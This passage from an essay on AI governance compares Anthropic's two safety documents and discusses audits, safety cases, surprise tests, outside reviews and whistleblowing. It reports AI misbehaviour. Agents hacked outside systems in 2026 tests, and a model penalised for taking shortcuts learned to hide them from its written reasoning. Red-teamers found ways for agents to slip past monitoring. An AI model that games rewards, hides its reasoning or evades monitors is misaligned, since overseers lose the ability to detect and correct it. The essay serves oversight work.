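| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; AI that automates research |
| What counts as a catastrophe | Under SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats" |
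| How Anthropic can change it | By publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days | With the board's approval, by publishing the new version no later than the day it takes effect |
| Who outside can enforce it | California's Attorney General | Nobody |

The law led to a compliance framework that is broader than the scaling policy in at least one respect. Cyberattacks are a main subject of the framework, but the scaling policy has no separate threshold for them. This addition is significant because AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI later hacked other organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

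Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but the company did not list this danger when it announced its compliance framework. The threshold would fit SB 53 awkwardly. According to a legislative analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. AI research that moves too fast for anyone to check may not cause such an incident until much later.

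### Does the split protect the safety policy?

Anthropic can be more candid in a document that nobody can sue over. It has published a list of its own lapses under its scaling policy. If that policy had been its legal framework, each lapse could have been a violation of the law, and its lawyers would have had good reason to keep the list private. They might also have objected to ambitious public goals such as the one on jailbreaks.

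The drawback of this candor is that some of Anthropic's most important promises have no outside enforcer. For example, Anthropic has declared its threshold for automated AI research met, so its scaling policy now calls for it to have AI search the logs of its critical development work for security threats and suspicious behavior, including by its own models. The Attorney General could sue under SB 53 over a failure to do this only if the compliance framework contained a similar promise.

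Combining the scaling policy and the legal framework in a single document might not have given outsiders much more. Anthropic could still have dropped its general promise to pause, because it published its reasons. In December, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly", referring to practices such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models. The law does little to stop a company from abandoning a commitment in public. But because the documents are separate, the Attorney General can't enforce the scaling policy between revisions.

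In June 2026, Anthropic proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal listed AI that automates its own research among the catastrophic risks. Under such a law, the government would also oversee the threshold that Anthropic now polices largely by itself.

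### Safety staff who decide, compliance staff who check

A company can also divide the work. A technical safety team designs the tests, judges the results and can stop a release. Compliance staff keep the inventory, track the legal deadlines and check that the team tested the version the company released. They tell the board about any exception, but they don't decide whether a model is too dangerous. METR's example framework similarly separates responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting the people who manage them, and checking the result.

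Anthropic's scaling policy concentrates these jobs much more in one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions on models and receives reports of violations. As protections, staff can report instead to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, complaints about the officer can go to a board member, and the board gets quarterly updates. But under the 2011 guidance for banks, auditors who had validated models were not supposed to assess the overall system. By that standard, someone other than the officer should decide what an ambiguous sentence in the policy means. Much can depend on that decision, as OpenAI's dispute over the words "in conjunction with" showed.

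Dividing the work between a safety team and compliance staff also has risks. If a test is missing, the safety team may assume that compliance would have noticed, while compliance assumes that the safety team had a reason to skip it. Compliance staff may also confirm only that a report exists, so at least one of them, or an outside expert, needs enough technical knowledge to repeat a few of the tests.

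Fully integrating AI safety into the compliance program makes the most sense where harm is frequent enough to measure and the law already covers most of it, as with a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring tool. Integration also requires a compliance department that managers listen to, because a weak one can't give the safety team any authority.

The case for a separate policy is strongest at frontier developers, because the worst dangers from their models are rare, only partly covered by law, and hard to test for without new research. Since nobody outside can enforce such a policy, the team responsible for it needs the power to stop a release, and outsiders need to see enough of its evidence to notice if it never uses that power. The same developers also have legal duties with fixed deadlines, which compliance staff are better placed to meet, so they need both a safety team and compliance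 staff.

A start-up with one compliance officer can't divide the work this way, but most start-ups buy their AI from a larger company that has already tested it, so the officer can keep the inventory and ask the vendor for test results. For a tool that makes decisions about people, she may also need to pay an outside specialist to test it on the start-up's own data, and she needs the chief executive to agree, before the results arrive, that a bad result will delay the launch.

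## How can a control be kept working, and how would anyone know?

A chief executive may agree to delay a launch if a test result is bad, keep to that agreement the first time, and forget it by the third launch. The test itself can also become less useful, for example when new staff run it from a script without asking whether it still suits the product. The log looks the same in either case, so a company has to measure something else to know whether a control still works.

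### Counting work and counting effects

Companies can easily count the reviews they completed and the staff they trained. These counts have some use, since a review that never happened can't have caught anything. Signs of effect are more useful, because they would change if the control stopped working:

| Record of activity | Sign of effect | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed before launch | Launches that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped | A good team fixes problems before the review, and a weak reviewer can ask for trivial changes |
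| Staff trained to spot errors | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| A written shutdown procedure | Time it takes to stop a system in a drill | The drill may leave out the decision to stop |
| Incident reports filed | Share of incidents that staff find before outsiders report them | A company scores well if outsiders can't see its failures |

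The shutdown time needs a careful definition. OpenAI's 35-second limit starts when someone orders a halt, but the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. A drill that starts with the first suspicious action would also measure the longer delay before the order.

For more than a decade, computer security firms have tracked who finds incidents first. According to Mandiant's annual "M-Trends" reports, outsiders had alerted 94% of the victims whose break-ins it investigated in 2011, and the attackers had been inside for a median of 416 days before discovery. For 2024, the figures were 57% and 11 days. Better monitoring explains some of the improvement, but ransomware gangs also shorten the time by announcing themselves to demand payment.

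Planting faults is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch them, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted faults could still be missing about one in seven, because someone with that miss rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Planted faults can also help a company estimate how many real ones remain, a method software engineers have used since the 1970s. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted faults and also find 12 real ones, there were probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, so about three remain. This assumes that the real faults are no harder to find than the planted ones.

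### How much a passed audit should reassure anyone

The choice of test matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms have a working control. An audit of their records passes 95% of those firms, but it also passes 80% of the others, because a broken control can still produce tidy records. The audit passes 475 firms with a working control and 400 without one. A customer who learns that a firm passed should raise her confidence that its control works only from 50% to 54%.

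Now suppose the auditor plants faults instead, and that 90% of the firms with a working control pass but only 20% of the others do. The passes are then 450 and 100, and confidence rises to 82%. In general, if a share *p* of firms have a working control, and the test passes a share *a* of them and a share *b* of the rest, the chance that a firm that passed has a working control is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

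The ratio of *a* to *b* determines how much a pass should change anyone's mind. It is about 1.2 for the audit of records and 4.5 for the planted faults. Even if the audits were independent, a firm would have to pass nine audits of records in a row to justify as much confidence as one pass on the planted faults. In practice, an auditor who wrongly trusted the records last year will probably do so again.

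The audit of records works better for catching bad firms. Only 125 firms fail it, and 100 of them have a broken control. A failed audit therefore deserves much more attention than a passed one.

The advantage of planted faults lasts only while firms can't prepare for them. If firms with broken controls learned what the planted faults look like and 70% of those firms passed, a pass would raise confidence that a control works only to 56%. Nobody knows the true pass rates for AI audits. To estimate them, someone would have to recheck a sample of firms, as the engineers in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' pollution readings.

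### How a penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts

People can learn to satisfy a measure without changing the conduct behind it, and so can an AI model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty also affected the reasoning the model wrote out before answering.

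During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

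A company can make the same mistake with its staff. If it cuts a manager's bonus for every incident her team reports, it will probably receive fewer reports whether or not it has fewer incidents.

### What a safety case adds

A checklist records whether a company ran a test, but a safety case must also explain why the result means the danger is low. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers.

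The writer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and the writer states the assumptions and the conditions of use. Then someone else looks for flaws in the argument.

In a review that began at OpenAI in November 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research is assessing such claims to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Listing the claims separately makes it easier to see how they depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, for example, the absence of observed attempts is much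 less reassuring. Google's training run is a reason to examine the claim about monitors closely.

In principle, a safety case should help with means-ends decoupling, because the company has to explain how the test relates to the danger. But the most famous failure of a safety case was in aviation, a field with long experience of safety work.

In September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, probably because escaped fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. "The Nimrod Review" (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had written it between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

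Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how much work remained. QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly.

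The Nimrod team had an established method and an independent adviser, but everyone started by assuming the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be shorter and closer to the people who use the equipment.

OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of cases where a model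 misbehaved.

Unlike the Nimrod team, OpenAI can write the argument while it is still deciding whether to continue, but it faces similar pressure. A team that has spent months and a lot of money on a training run wants the argument to succeed, and it can treat the previous model's uneventful release as evidence of safety, as the Nimrod team did with the aircraft's 30 years in the air. OpenAI could reduce this bias by paying a second team to argue that the model is unsafe. It could also publish how many safety cases its reviewers rejected or sent back. If that number stayed at zero for several years, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the reviewers were approving everything they received.

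### Testing fewer controls, and testing them better

American financial auditors have already tried to move away from exhaustive checking. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of larger listed companies to examine the controls that keep the accounts accurate. Under the first standard that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) issued for these audits, in 2004, auditors tested so many minor controls that companies complained of enormous bills.

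In 2007 the board replaced it with Auditing Standard 5. Auditors now start from the accounts, ask where a serious error could arise, and concentrate on the controls that would prevent or catch it. They can use what they learned in earlier years and rely more on the company's internal auditors. They no longer have to evaluate how managers assess their own controls.

A 2009 Securities and Exchange Commission survey of companies found that the average yearly cost of complying had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Companies were also gaining experience, so the new standard may not account for the whole drop. But in "The Regulation of Public Company Auditing" (2010), Rajib Doogar, Padmakumar Sivadasan and Ira Solomon found that audit fees followed a client's risk of fraud more closely after the change, as they should under a risk-based standard.

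The evidence on quality is less encouraging. In 2012 the PCAOB reported that in 46 (15%) of the 309 audits it examined from its 2010 inspections, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. The preliminary figure for the 2011 inspections was 22%. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and the board had no comparable figure for the old standard, so these numbers can't show whether quality fell.

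One common fault in audits was to check that a manager had signed off on a review without finding out whether the review could have caught an error. In 2013 the board warned auditors that a signature by itself provides little or no evidence. In AI oversight, a reviewer's click to confirm the rejection of a job applicant calls for the same caution, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer could have caught a mistake.

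A company that triages its AI systems in the same way has to know which ones could do serious damage. Auditors have long experience of what makes an account misleading, but a company may rank an AI system as harmless because nobody has examined it. The company should therefore spend a small part of its review time on systems chosen at random from the bottom of the list. Random checks find fewer faults per hour than targeted ones, but they can show whether the company is targeting the right systems.

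### Removing controls and sharing evidence

A company can also free up time by dropping controls that no longer do anything. In "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff" (2018), the physician Melinda Ashton described how Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of four hospitals, asked its staff which parts of the electronic record were pointless. One answer was a box that nurses had to tick every hour to confirm they had checked on a patient. Removing it saved about 1,700 nursing hours a month. Nurses could spend that time with patients, though Ashton did not measure whether care improved.

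The safest way to find out whether a control still has any effect is to suspend it for a random share of low-risk cases and compare the results with the rest. This won't work for a control against a rare disaster, which may show no effect for ten years and still be worth keeping. The company should test such a control with planted faults or a drill before deciding whether to remove it. A review meant to remove useless controls can itself become a formality if every department fills in a yearly form stating that all its controls are still necessary. Managers may also use the review to remove controls that annoy them rather than those that do nothing, so the person who wants a launch to go ahead should not decide which release tests to drop.

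Using the same evidence for more than one requirement saves time without removing any controls. OpenAI has written one governance framework for both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which is easier to keep accurate than two separate documents. The framework uses the term "systemic" risk to cover the dangers that each law describes, and it also draws on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

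The main drawback of sharing evidence is that regulators also share its mistakes. Suppose each of two regulators has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If they test independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%, but if both rely on the same test, it stays at 60%. Regulators can share inventories and descriptions of a system with little risk. They should be slower to share the tests that matter most, because a single test that everyone accepts gives a company an obvious target to optimize for.

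### Tests that nobody expects

Unannounced tests can reveal failures that years of records have not shown. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration lost his post within hours of the report. In 2017, ABC reported a failure rate of around 80% in a new round of tests. The tests measured the problem well, but the agency evidently found it much harder to fix.

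Surprise does not help every kind of check. In "Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys" (2017), Lars Ehlers and colleagues reported a randomized trial in Danish public hospitals. Inspectors who arrived without warning found no more problems than those who had given notice, probably in part because much of what they examined, such as written guidelines and patient records, would have looked the same on any day. Surprise should matter more when a check tests how carefully people work. Gujarat's unannounced rechecks and California's random inspections both looked at physical conditions, and both were part of programs that reduced harm.

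AI companies can also test controls by replaying old failures. OpenAI recreated a small number of internal situations in which a model had taken actions it shouldn't have, then ran them with a new monitoring system switched on. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. This tests whether the safeguards work, because they could have failed. However, engineers who know about past incidents tend to build protections suited to those incidents, so the result may be weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of incident.

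Tip-offs and reused faults commonly turn unannounced tests into a formality. In April 2006, a message from the Transportation Security Administration's headquarters alerted airports to possible covert tests, and a House committee later held a hearing about it titled "Cover Blown". A hiring manager who is tested with the same misleading files every quarter will learn to recognize them, and may still only glance at real applicants' files.

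### How much outsiders can see

Outside reviewers find faults that a company's own staff have missed, if they have enough access. "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of tests of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, carried out by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. The company now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in its published report on the risk of sabotage.

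An audit of policies would probably not have had the same effect as these exercises, because the testers tried to defeat the monitoring instead of reading about it. OpenAI might have extended its monitoring anyway after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company rarely invites outsiders to test a system it already knows is broken, so some of the findings were probably new to OpenAI.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer reviews by Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz describes the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally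 confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the reviews and praised the choice of reviewers. He also pointed out that the reviews fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. The restriction on employees' statements seems the most serious limit. An engineer's remark that a test was rushed may be the most useful thing a reviewer hears, and also the hardest to prove from documents. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, but such a remark need not contain any. Anthropic promises the reviewers of its Risk Reports unredacted or minimally redacted copies, though even a full copy gives them less than access to the people and systems behind it.

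An outside review becomes a formality when the company chooses friendly reviewers, limits them to safe questions, or publishes their names and little else. Reviewers may also go easy on the company because they want to be invited back. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills that could help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards and access would not settle who picks the reviewer, which was the central problem in Gujarat. Readers can learn a good deal about a review from whether its report lists the questions the reviewers could not answer and explains why.

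### Employees who object

Before many disasters, somebody inside the organization knew about the danger. Kroll and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the weakness, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organizations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who criticize everything, and that they examine their own conduct after near misses as well as accidents.

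Research on corporate fraud supports taking such people seriously. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million reports to companies' internal hotlines. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because employees of well-run companies trust the hotline more, but the finding at least suggests that a board should not treat a rise in complaints as bad news.

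SB 53 requires large AI developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report a danger anonymously inside the company, and to give whoever reports one monthly updates on the company's response. A company could comply by writing "under review" each month. It could also appoint an official skeptic whom everyone learns to ignore. In "Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent" (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in an experiment that groups thought of more original solutions when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree.

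A board can check whether dissent still matters by asking which objections changed a decision in the past year and what happened to the people who raised them. If most of those people have left or stopped being promoted, their colleagues will have noticed, and the next engineer who doubts a test result may keep quiet.
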